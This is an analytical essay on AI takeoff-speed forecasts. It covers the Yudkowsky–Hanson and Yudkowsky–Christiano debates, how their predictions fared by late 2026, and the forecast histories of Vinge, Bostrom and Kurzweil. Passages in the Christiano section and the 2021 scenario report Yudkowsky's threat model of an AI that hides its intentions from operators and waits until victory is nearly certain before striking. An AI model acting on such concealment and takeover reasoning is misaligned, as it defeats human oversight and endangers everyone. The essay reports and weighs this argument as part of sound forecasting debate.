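Yudkowsky defended the idea of a fast takeoff at length against Robin Hanson, in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review that scores the debate prediction by prediction, quotes his definition of the claim. He thought there would likely be a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, leaving one AI far smarter than anything else around and probably with full molecular nanotechnology. "Local" meant that one AI, which the debaters pictured as a brain in a box in a basement,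 would pull ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but he thought the whole economy would speed up together.

In a post that he and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

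The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start in such a general technology, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson explained that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

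Yudkowsky answered that the cases differ in what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. A better mouse makes a programmer slightly quicker but doesn't change the programmer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the thing that does the designing. He thought this difference, together with the way early wins help produce later ones, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

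He also had two reasons to think the gains would stay in one place. He argued first that AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that an improvement to one would be of little use to another. Second, he argued that even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts of an apple and build on them separately, so their thoughts would be "written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always start out in a confusing variety of styles and then converge, after which people can share improvements easily.

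Yudkowsky's other reason was that he thought intelligence depends mostly on algorithms. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he believed that most of the difference in ability came from how the brains work. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. If so, an AI could become vastly smarter without buying or building any hardware, and nobody outside the project would notice. Hanson expected superintelligence to need vast computing power and, above all, vast content, meaning accumulated knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project led by Eurisko's inventor Douglas Lenat, whose staff were entering facts about the world by hand.

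A hard takeoff in this sense can follow a slow project. In his reply on growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky allowed for years of work before the AI reached a critical point. Growth at that rate, about one doubling every two and a half hours for 66 doublings, would start only once each improvement led to at least one more of the same size.

His usual comparison is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases an average of 0.98 more, the reaction has practically died out after 1,000 generations. If each releases 1.02, a single neutron has become about 400 million. Engineers might spend years raising the average from 0.98 to 1.02, and the pile would look much the same throughout.

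The reply makes the claim of a hard takeoff more plausible but also harder to test, because people who expect gradual progress throughout and people who expect an explosion after a critical point both predict a long period of gradual progress first.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson probably did a little better on the predictions that later events could settle, though it says that a different weighting of the topics could make the two about equal or put Hanson well ahead. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc was a dead end, and his view that AI would come before scanned human brains looks much better than Hanson's. Hanson was right about sharing between AI systems, since developers converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the Transformer. They routinely reuse what one network has learned in another, and can sometimes merge two versions of a network by averaging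 their internal numbers.

The review also sides with Hanson on hardware. It dates the present era of AI to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and argues that AlexNet's most important feature was code that ran on graphics chips, which let its makers train a far larger network than before. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in training doubled about every six months, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. Yudkowsky had said he couldn't rule out a large agency building an AI on huge amounts of hardware, but he didn't expect it.

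By 2013 he had also given up one detail of the 1999 script. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him saying that the work didn't necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement". He still pictured a single project, far more concerned about safety than any that existed then.

### The argument with Christiano

By 2021 the main alternative to Yudkowsky's view was that of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or 4%. If he was right, people would live through some very strange years before superintelligence arrived.

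Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff speed on 14 September. Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He considered it almost certain that the economy would not double over a four-year period before then.

Yudkowsky relied heavily on the comparison with chimpanzees. They have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, he said, but nothing like 10% of the human effect on the world. So an AI with nearly all the necessary parts might achieve almost nothing, and the next one might achieve everything. Christiano had already answered in his essay that evolution hadn't selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make AI useful at every step, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this was only a reason AI *might* be different. The chimpanzee example shows that a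 small change in design can produce a huge change in ability, but not how likely AI developers are to come across such a change before they have built many useful systems without it.

Yudkowsky also argued that smooth progress in ability can lead to sudden changes in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what its actions meant would do nothing suspicious, because its operators might catch it, but one that could hide everything might strike. He added that regulation would keep earlier systems from visibly affecting the economy. Companies could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would change little.

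Christiano also expected the feedback loop, but he thought it would start slowly. At some point AI would double the productivity of the whole field of AI research. If that first doubling took a year, the next might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. Worley's sum for the chips then gives a total of two years, so even a "slow" takeoff could end in an explosion. The two men disagreed about how long the first doubling would take. If AI is doubling in power once a day when it overtakes human researchers, the same sum comes to two days.

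Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double in ten seconds. If it sped up gradually, he argued, it should pass them when it was about as fast as they were. Yudkowsky didn't accept that anyone could measure the speed of AI research well enough to make the comparison. He said he lived in "a mental world full of weird prototypes". He later noted that the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile had both come from outside the areas where most of the money was going. He thought the system that ended the world could also come from a neglected area, without any earlier version having made anyone rich.

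The clearest test in the exchange was Christiano's prediction that the industry would have invested trillions of dollars in AI before a takeoff, and would probably be earning trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. When Christiano raised AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, "hence doesn't happen". But he didn't want to be too definite before he understood what Christiano meant by the phrase.

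He softened this the next day. He still expected dangerous AI to come from a small, obscure project, but he could imagine it coming from a well-known and profitable approach with dozens of competitors, even one squarely in the direction of the "gold rush". He thought that would be unlike most of the history of technology, and that everyone would still die.

### Whether events went Yudkowsky's way

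Christiano also said that Yudkowsky's views had been much more wrong than right about the years from 2015 to 2020. Yudkowsky replied that, on the scale between himself and Hanson, events had fallen on "a much more Eliezerish side than Eliezer". He granted that this was "a case of me being wrong", meaning that he had been too moderate.

Yudkowsky was more specific a few days later, in written comments to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. In the exchange, which he published with Tallinn and Bensinger, he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had defended against Hanson.

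Yudkowsky has a good case on generality. Hanson had expected broad ability to come from a huge stock of knowledge that people built up piece by piece, but GPT-3 picked up a wide range of skills from one training process on ordinary text. Events perhaps went even further in this direction than Yudkowsky had expected. But the two men disagreed about several things, which a single scale between them hides, and events moved towards Hanson's view on computing power and sharing. Fast progress from ever larger machines is also different from fast progress by a small project in a basement.

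Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past surprises without saying beforehand what he expected. The two tried to agree on a bet about Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote computer code. Christiano expected its income to start small and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He may have been honest about what he knew, but his view allowed for both outcomes, so it would deserve little credit for predicting either one.

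In the comments to Tallinn, Yudkowsky was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could go on to reach superintelligence if it had access to its own source code and could test changes on copies of itself. He was less sure about AIs below that level, though he thought even one less intelligent than a human might do it.

Tallinn pictured the threshold as the edge of a pit, and Yudkowsky added a "slide" leading up to it, along which an AI improves as people give it more computing power. Yudkowsky firmly expected the AI to fall into the pit, but said his model did not strongly constrain how fast it would move down the slide. In his 1999 scenario, by contrast, the AI went from bottleneck to Singularity in one morning and part of an afternoon.

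The 1999 and 2021 scenarios have similar-sounding endings, but they also differ in what happens quickly. The AI's improvement takes hours in the 1999 version, while in the 2021 version everyone dies within the same second, when the AI may already have been ready for some time. Yudkowsky explained that an AI which was 90% sure of victory would stay hidden and wait until it was almost completely sure. The victims would see what looked like an extremely fast takeoff, even if the AI had taken years to become dangerous.

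### What the 2025 book needs

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier argued that the book's case rests on a fast takeoff, which Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend. She counted two sentences on the idea in the introduction. They write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test", but she thought this followed only if superintelligence would be so unlike earlier AIs that nobody could learn from them. If progress is continuous, even if fairly quick, people should in her view get several chances.

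Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments didn't depend on a fast takeoff. The novelist and alignment researcher Max Harms argued this at more length in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that in the central story of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control, and said they had designed it that way to show that they didn't need the assumption. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Earlier spaceflight is relevant to deflecting it, but there is still only one attempt, because a failure would be global and permanent. Similarly, he argued, failing with a weaker AI may teach people something, but it doesn't give them experience of an AI strong enough to take over the world.

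In the comments, Collier conceded that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate. She still argued that the story makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and the systems before it.

The book's online supplement supports Harms on what the argument formally requires. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that slow development would also very likely be catastrophic, and explain, "Our predictions are about endpoints, not pathways." For all they know, AI could become truly dangerous in six months, or the field could stall for six years and then need another six to develop a new insight. In either case, they argue, AIs would keep improving and humans wouldn't keep up, so power would pass to the AIs.

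Yudkowsky and Soares also write in the supplement that they still expect something faster. Their answer to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* begins with "Probably." They grant that the length of the tasks AIs can complete has followed a smooth exponential curve, but repeat the chain reaction analogy. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, their best guess is that an important boundary separates present AIs from ones that can develop their own technologies, like the boundary between chimpanzees and humans. They add that the argument doesn't require such a gap, and that they used a single AI partly because a story full of rival AIs would be harder to write.

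The book's argument requires a point after which mistakes are irreversible, and it requires the lessons from weaker AIs to be insufficient at that point. Both could hold even if the takeoff lasts longer than hours or weeks, but a slow takeoff makes the second less certain. As an invented example, suppose someone puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 60%, and the chance of disaster at 95% if the takeoff is fast and 70% if it is slow. They would then put the total risk of disaster at 85%, and this would fall to 70% if they became sure that the takeoff will be slow. So Harms can be right that the conclusion survives even if Collier is right that confidence in it should change.

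In 2026 Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* and *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The themes in their titles, a legal remedy and an irreversible first attempt, don't depend on takeoff speed either. A ban would even be easier to justify to the public if takeoff were slow, since people would have more time to see the danger coming.

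### The five parts and the AI of late 2026

By late 2026 several companies with enormous computing budgets were competing to build the most capable AI. Hundreds of millions of people used their products, and AI did a growing share of the research behind the next models. No takeoff had occurred. This evidence supports the five parts of the early belief to very different degrees.

| Part | Early form | Later form | Evidence by late 2026 |
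|---|---|---|---|
| Small project | One institute with a basement lab (1999) | One AI ahead of the rest is the best guess, but not essential (2025) | Against a small project; one large company could still pull ahead |
| Little computing power | A cluster (2001) or a desktop computer (2008) | No firm requirement either way | Against it as the way to the first powerful AI; untested as a minimum |
| Quiet world beforehand | "Nothing much happens" (1999) | Trillions in earlier investment unlikely, but possible (2021) | Against |
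| Nanotechnology as the means | An assembler within an hour or two (1999) | One way among several for an AI to win (2021) | Untested |
| Speed | Five hours (1999) | A runaway above some threshold, after an approach of unknown length (2021) | Against a quick pass through the human range; the runaway is untested |

The idea that a small project could win has fared badly, for the reasons Hanson gave. Companies copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and build on the same basic design. The supplement to the book cites ChatGPT as an AI that was almost alone in its class at its release. This is a fair example of a lead, but OpenAI was already large and well funded, and its rivals caught up. A bigger lead is still possible. *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that if AI improves only its own software, the explosion would by default concentrate power in one company or country,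 but that if AI also improves chip design and manufacture, the gains would spread across many countries and industries. Whether one project can win therefore depends partly on whether software improvements alone are enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

Nobody has shown that a human-level mind couldn't run on a 1996 desktop, but the expectation that better algorithms would produce one before powerful hardware did was wrong. Yudkowsky's own policy now reflects the importance of hardware. He and Soares want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024, a rule that would be pointless if computing power hardly mattered. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of such chips, more than a thousand times their limit. Such a low limit makes sense if they fear that better algorithms will eventually need very little computing power,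 as Yudkowsky thought in 2008. An AI that starts in a giant data centre might discover those algorithms itself, but governments would be able to see the data centre.

Events have most plainly contradicted the prediction of a quiet world. Collier put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week in September 2025, and investment has followed Christiano's picture much more closely than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had expected regulation to hold back AI's effect on the economy, but most chatbots and coding assistants didn't need regulatory approval. He had partly foreseen this, telling Christiano that if he had to bet on a jump in income somewhere, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as coding. Christiano's prediction that world output would double in four years before a takeoff is still open. Output is growing nowhere near the 19% a year this would require, so the doubling might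 yet fail to come first.

AI systems can predict the shapes of proteins, the first step in the route to nanotechnology that Yudkowsky described in 2007, but nobody has built a protein machine that copies itself and goes on to build better ones. He has kept the idea, and Collier found "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond" in the 2025 book, but it has a smaller place in the argument. In 2021 he offered it as a lower bound on how badly humanity should expect to lose, reasoning that a superintelligence would do at least as well as any plan a human could think of. If this kind of nanotechnology proved impossible, an AI would have to use slower methods, such as ordinary robots or engineered diseases, and people would have longer to respond.

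Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. AI systems have instead spent years in that range, better than nearly everyone at some tasks and worse than most people at others. This counts against a sudden jump through human ability, which was part of the argument that AI would take people by surprise. It is weaker evidence about what happens above that range, where he had been sure that progress would be fast.

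The automation of AI research is more direct evidence, because it is the feedback loop itself. AIs now help to design, program and test their successors, but this has not set off runaway improvement within days or weeks, which Yudkowsky compared in a 2007 talk to a balanced pen tipping over. Christiano had predicted this gradual start. Yudkowsky can answer that AI doesn't yet do *all* the research and that the loop is still below its critical point, like a nuclear pile in which each neutron releases 0.98 more. That answer is consistent with everything he has argued since 2008, but he would have to concede that a partial loop can run for a long time without exploding, a period that the 1999 scenario did not include.

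Whether the complete loop would explode, and how fast, is still an open question. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth towards infinite speed at a fixed date, as in Worley's example, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the time each round of the loop takes to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each round takes a month, the AI can't complete more than twelve rounds in a year, however clever it becomes.

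Growth could still be enormous. If the first round doubled the AI's ability, the second quadrupled it, the third multiplied it by eight and so on, the total gain would pass twenty orders of magnitude in the twelfth month, though it would never become infinite. Such a takeoff would last much longer than a week but still move much faster than any government is used to acting. To take off in anything like the five hours of the 1999 script, an AI would have to complete each round of improvement in minutes, which rules out training a new model from scratch each time.

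## Vinge, Bostrom, Kurzweil and others: ranges, postscripts and fixed dates

Around the turn of the century, Yudkowsky and several other writers predicted when smarter-than-human intelligence would arrive. In 1993 Vernor Vinge gave a range of years, which he was still repeating in 2011. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case for expecting superintelligence by 2033 and later added four dated postscripts to his paper. Ray Kurzweil chose 2029 and 2045 and has kept both. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who worked on building AI, also made forecasts. Legg held to one date, while Goertzel gave several that depended on effort and money.

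Their main dates run from 2028 to 2045, so as of December 2026 none has failed yet. But readers can already compare how each author treated his forecast over the years, and how easy it was to tell when he had changed his mind.

### Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." In the body, he mentions the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a forecast that always stays thirty years away, Vinge added calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

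The two statements don't quite match, because thirty years from March 1993 ended in March 2023, seven years before the end of the window. Nobody had created a superhuman intelligence by then, and whether anyone had "the technological means" to do so depends on what counts as having them.

Vinge based the window largely on decades of steady improvement in computer hardware. He reports that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how far hardware was from matching the brain. Most thought it would take ten to forty years, or until sometime between 2002 and 2032, which is close to his own window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

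If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a 1,000-fold gap closes in 15 years and a ten-billion-fold gap in 50, so these minorities would have expected parity in about 2007 and 2042. But Vinge thought that if the larger gap was right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. In that case, he thought, the Singularity might never come.

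He also expected many false starts in software, so thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This makes 2030 look early for the end of the window. If hardware might not match the brain until 2032, waiting for computers ten times as powerful would add another five years.

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology, and that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building AI. These several routes make his forecast more likely to come true but harder to judge, since a team of people and machines could be superhuman by one standard and ordinary by another. In 1993, he already thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

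In the essay, Vinge quotes I. J. Good's judgement from the 1960s that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He doesn't comment on Good's date, although only seven years of the century were left and he himself didn't expect the event before 2005.

### What Vinge said as 2005 passed

Vinge correctly predicted that the Singularity would not happen before 2005, the early end of his window. He therefore had no failed forecast to explain that year, unlike someone who had named 2005 as the likely date.

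In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with his added notes, Vinge (2013) wrote of the range, "Now in 2003, I still think this time-range statement is reasonable." His slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005) called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely future that didn't involve a catastrophe, and gave no year for it.

Someone can call the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future and still think it probably won't happen. They could, for example, give it a 30% chance, catastrophe another 30%, and four other futures 10% each.

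Vinge also went on making the stronger claim. Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) quotes him as saying he would "personally be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030". In October of that year, McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, read him the sentence about thirty years and asked whether things were still on track. Vinge answered with the window instead, which gave him seven more years, and said he thought they were. He then made his one explicit amendment to the forecast, which was to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war.

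A nuclear war in 2020 that set technology back a century would have made the forecast wrong under the 1993 wording, but under the amended wording it would only have prevented anyone from testing it. The exception is reasonable, and it has made no difference so far because no such war has occurred.

In notes for a July 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) wrote that friends kept asking him, "So Vernor, are we on schedule?" and that he still held to the schedule in his 1993 essay. He gave Ottinger (2011) the same answer a year later in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, adding that the essay still did a good job on many of the issues. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his web page of essays and talks, lists the 1993 essay without any notice of revision.

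Repeating a forecast window unchanged can reflect a change in beliefs, because a date after the window becomes more likely as its early years pass without the event. Suppose that by "surprised" Vinge meant a 10% chance before 2005 and a 10% chance after 2030, with the remaining 80% spread evenly between them. If all he had learned since 1993 was that the Singularity hadn't happened, the chance of a date after 2030 would have risen to about 14% by August 2011. By December 2026 it would be about 44%, and a date after 2030 would hardly be surprising. To keep saying that he would be surprised, a forecaster needs some evidence that progress has kept up with the schedule.

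Vinge kept his date but changed his view of which technology might meet it. In 2010 he noted that supercomputers were performing a thousand trillion operations per second, in line with Moravec's projection. He was less sure which route would succeed. In 2009 he told McCauley that "pure AI has been in eclipse", while networks of small computers built into everyday objects were doing very well. By 2010 he called such networks a "clearcut, credible path".

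Vinge regarded the number of possible routes as one of the strongest arguments for expecting the Singularity. Having several routes improves the odds, but by less than it would if the routes were independent. Most of them need better software, so a general failure to write it would block several at once.

### Vinge's tests for failure and his view of takeoff

In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that his original essay had left out the strongest argument against the Singularity, which is that people might never organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. He made this into a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. A million-fold increase in hardware power would then improve software only twice as much as a thousand-fold increase. If hardware improved exponentially, software would improve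 only linearly, and there would be no explosion.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described the signs that the Singularity was not going to happen. Attempts to use more powerful hardware would fail ever more spectacularly. Demand for advanced chips would fall because nobody could use them properly, and manufacturers would slow down even though they had not reached a physical limit. By 2040, nerds in old people's homes would be asking where the Singularity was. He still thought the Singularity more likely than any of the non-catastrophic alternatives he described.

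Vinge listed in advance the signs that would show he was wrong, which few forecasters do. The signs are trends that people can watch, so the list is useful well before 2030. So far, the trend in demand for hardware has supported his forecast, since AI companies have been buying advanced chips in enormous quantities.

News reports made his date harder to follow. The headline of IT World Canada's 2007 interview, *AI will surpass human intelligence after 2020*, looks like a new forecast, and the introduction says he expected the Singularity any time after 2020. But in the interview itself, Vinge speaks only of "the next few decades". A reader who saw only the headline might think he had moved the start of his window by fifteen years.

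Vinge's view of takeoff speed changed more than his dates, though not by much. His 1993 essay allows for a change "in the blink of an eye". In his 2003 notes he distinguished a hard takeoff, lasting a few hundred hours, from a soft one lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. His 2005 slides refer to reasons for finding a hard takeoff plausible and even likely. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he said only that a hard takeoff was "imaginable", and that most of his friends who discussed the Singularity thought such a takeoff terribly unlikely.

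He gave two arguments for taking it seriously. The first was that early humans changed their surroundings much faster than other animals could adapt, so something smarter than humans might be faster again. The second was the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread to nearly every vulnerable computer in the world in about 20 minutes. In an essay of the same year, which Gizmodo excerpted, he used both to explain how one successful experiment might transform the world within hours. The worm shows how fast an AI might take over computers, but it is weak evidence of how fast one could become more intelligent, because it spread by making identical copies of itself and never became more capable.

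Unlike the young Yudkowsky, Vinge found a hard takeoff frightening. He recommended amplifying human intelligence partly because researchers might then be able to keep up. By 2010 he had also begun comparing the coming era to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years. He thought the new era might produce as much variety in decades, which suggests a slower change than a takeoff completed in an afternoon.

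### Bostrom's hardware estimate

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, or by 2033. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He began by working out the brain's computing power.

Bostrom bases his high estimate on the signals passing between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons). Each synapse carries about 100 signals per second, and each signal contains about 5 bits of information. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he writes as 10¹⁷ operations per second.

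Moravec's estimate is the low one, at 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 1,000 per neuron. He had again scaled up from the retina, and the result was ten times his 1988 figure. Bostrom thought the true figure couldn't be much higher than 10¹⁷ but might be much lower, because neurons often fire together in large groups, which makes some of their processing redundant.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching Moravec's figure would take about six doublings. Assuming doubling times of twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom concluded that supercomputers would reach it between 2004 and 2008. For the high estimate he gave 2015 to 2024. These dates follow from the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which is a little over seventeen doublings away. He added up to ten years before AI researchers, and not just the owners of the world's best supercomputers,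 would have machines this powerful.

He wrote that Moore's law, the trend he was extending, probably couldn't predict much beyond the next fifteen years, although he saw no particular reason for it to stop. The later dates therefore fall outside the period for which he trusted his method.

The software estimate was much less precise. Bostrom proposed copying the brain's basic principles of learning, and made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about them in about fifteen years, or by 2012. He argued that they might need fewer details than expected, because the cortex starts out flexible. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. In another experiment, people blind since early life used their visual cortex to read Braille. If experience shapes the cortex this much, programmers might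 not have to write each ability separately.

Bostrom rightly expected more from networks that learn than from Cyc and its hand-entered facts, but he was wrong about how to train them. He thought backpropagation, the standard training method, scaled badly to large networks, and he looked to the brain for something better. Developers still use backpropagation to train the leading models, and they didn't need neuroscientists to work out how the brain learns first.

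Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, since faster chips alone would speed up its thinking and developers could copy a skill from one AI to another. He doesn't show how he arrived at 2033. His latest hardware date, 2024, plus the full ten years he allowed for researchers to get access, gives 2034, so he may have reached the date this way.

### The four postscripts

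| Date | What Bostrom reported | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | The US government had ordered a supercomputer with 10¹³ operations per second for 2000 | None; hardware was on schedule or slightly ahead |
| August 2000 | IBM planned a machine with over 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 2005 | None, but he now applied Moore's law to computing power per dollar |
| October 2005 | The fastest supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, above Moravec's figure for the brain | None stated; he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI |
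| March 2008 | He explained what he had meant by "the case for" | Less than a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033 |

The change in August 2000 was sensible because engineers were getting more power by connecting many processors, so the speed of a single chip no longer showed how much computing power an AI project could afford. Bostrom suggested asking how much $100 million would buy. He also acknowledged that software progress was harder to quantify, so his answer to "Is progress still on schedule?" covered only hardware, the easier half of the problem.

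By October 2005, his low hardware forecast had come true within its range. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2018, also within the range he had given. His hardware forecasts were good, but, as with Moravec's, human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware.

The 2005 postscript contains a reason to expect a longer wait, though Bostrom doesn't use it that way. The Blue Brain project planned to simulate neurons in much more detail than he had assumed. He estimated that simulating a whole brain in that detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, roughly a hundred times his original high estimate. With his two doubling times, supercomputers would reach this between about 2022 and 2030. The higher requirement wouldn't matter if a simpler simulation was enough, as he had always thought likely. He never revisited his guess that neuroscientists would know enough by 2012,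 and he added no postscript that year.

Only the fourth postscript concerns Bostrom's own degree of belief. He wrote that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and hadn't meant to deny that one could also make a case against. "All things considered", he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

This could be a clarification or a retreat, but most of the evidence favours clarification. The original paper calls the necessary hardware "likely", but says only that it is "not implausible" to expect the software principles within fifteen years. Bostrom's *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003) defends giving a "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within fifty years, which is compatible with less than even odds by 2033. His 1998 statement that software might follow adequate hardware in as little as a few years, though there was no way to be sure,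 points towards a retreat. He gave no overall probability before 2008, so readers can't calculate how much his estimate changed, if at all.

People have continued to treat 2033 as Bostrom's prediction. Kevin Kelly included it in a list of Singularity dates, and Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects AI forecasts, gives 2033 as the "predicted arrival" and marks the prediction as open. The site quotes Bostrom as writing "the next [i.e. this] century". The bracketed words come from his 2008 postscript, not the original abstract, and appear in the passage where he explains that he thought superintelligence by 2033 was less likely than not.

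Bostrom was even more cautious in *Superintelligence* (2014). He included a graph of world economic output, almost flat for ten thousand years and then nearly vertical, but didn't extend it to a date for AI. He reported surveys in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and thought these figures left too little probability for later dates. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes his comparison of humanity to children playing with a bomb: "We have little idea when the detonation will occur". He argued in the book that the problem of controlling a superintelligence is worth working on even without knowing when it will arrive.

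### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has changed his dates least. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* article, traces his 2029 date for human-level AI to 1999 and says he expected such AI once technology could perform a trillion operations per second. That threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the supercomputer Bostrom used as his starting point had already passed it in 1997. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) operations per second and expected an ordinary personal computer to reach this around 2020, which left nearly ten years to develop the software by 2029.

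In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI and set the Singularity at 2045. He calculated that the machine intelligence created annually by then would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He expected AI to surpass humans soon after 2029, with about sixteen years of very fast but continuous change before what he calls the Singularity. Vinge's 2005 slides accordingly list the book under soft takeoffs.

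Vinge used "singularity" for the creation of superhuman intelligence, which Kurzweil expected at around the same time as Vinge did. Comparisons of the two men often miss this. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, for example, puts Kurzweil's forecast at around 2045 and Vinge's before 2030, as if they disagreed by fifteen years or more.

Kurzweil repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported that he still held to them. He now describes 2045 as the year people merge with AI and increase their intelligence perhaps a millionfold. In 2005 he had compared the annual output of machine intelligence with that of all humanity. These descriptions measure different things, so anyone checking the forecast in 2045 will first have to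 choose one.

The 2029 forecast has a clearer test. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who conversed with it at length couldn't reliably tell it from a person. Each put up $10,000 for charity. Under the detailed rules they agreed on, fooling people in casual conversation wouldn't be enough to win.

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in his 1999 book, and judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, a success rate of 86%. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI forecasts, reported that independent volunteers had judged fewer than half of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true. When he repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, volunteers judged more than half false.

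Much of the difference comes from how strictly one reads the predictions. If a device exists but hardly anyone uses it, the person who predicted it may count that as a success, while someone who expected it in every home may not. The volunteers' verdict on the predictions for 2019 is a reason to doubt Kurzweil's sense of how quickly people adopt technology. It is weaker evidence against his 2029 date for human-level AI, because he could be wrong about many consumer products and still be right about AI.

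### Legg and Goertzel

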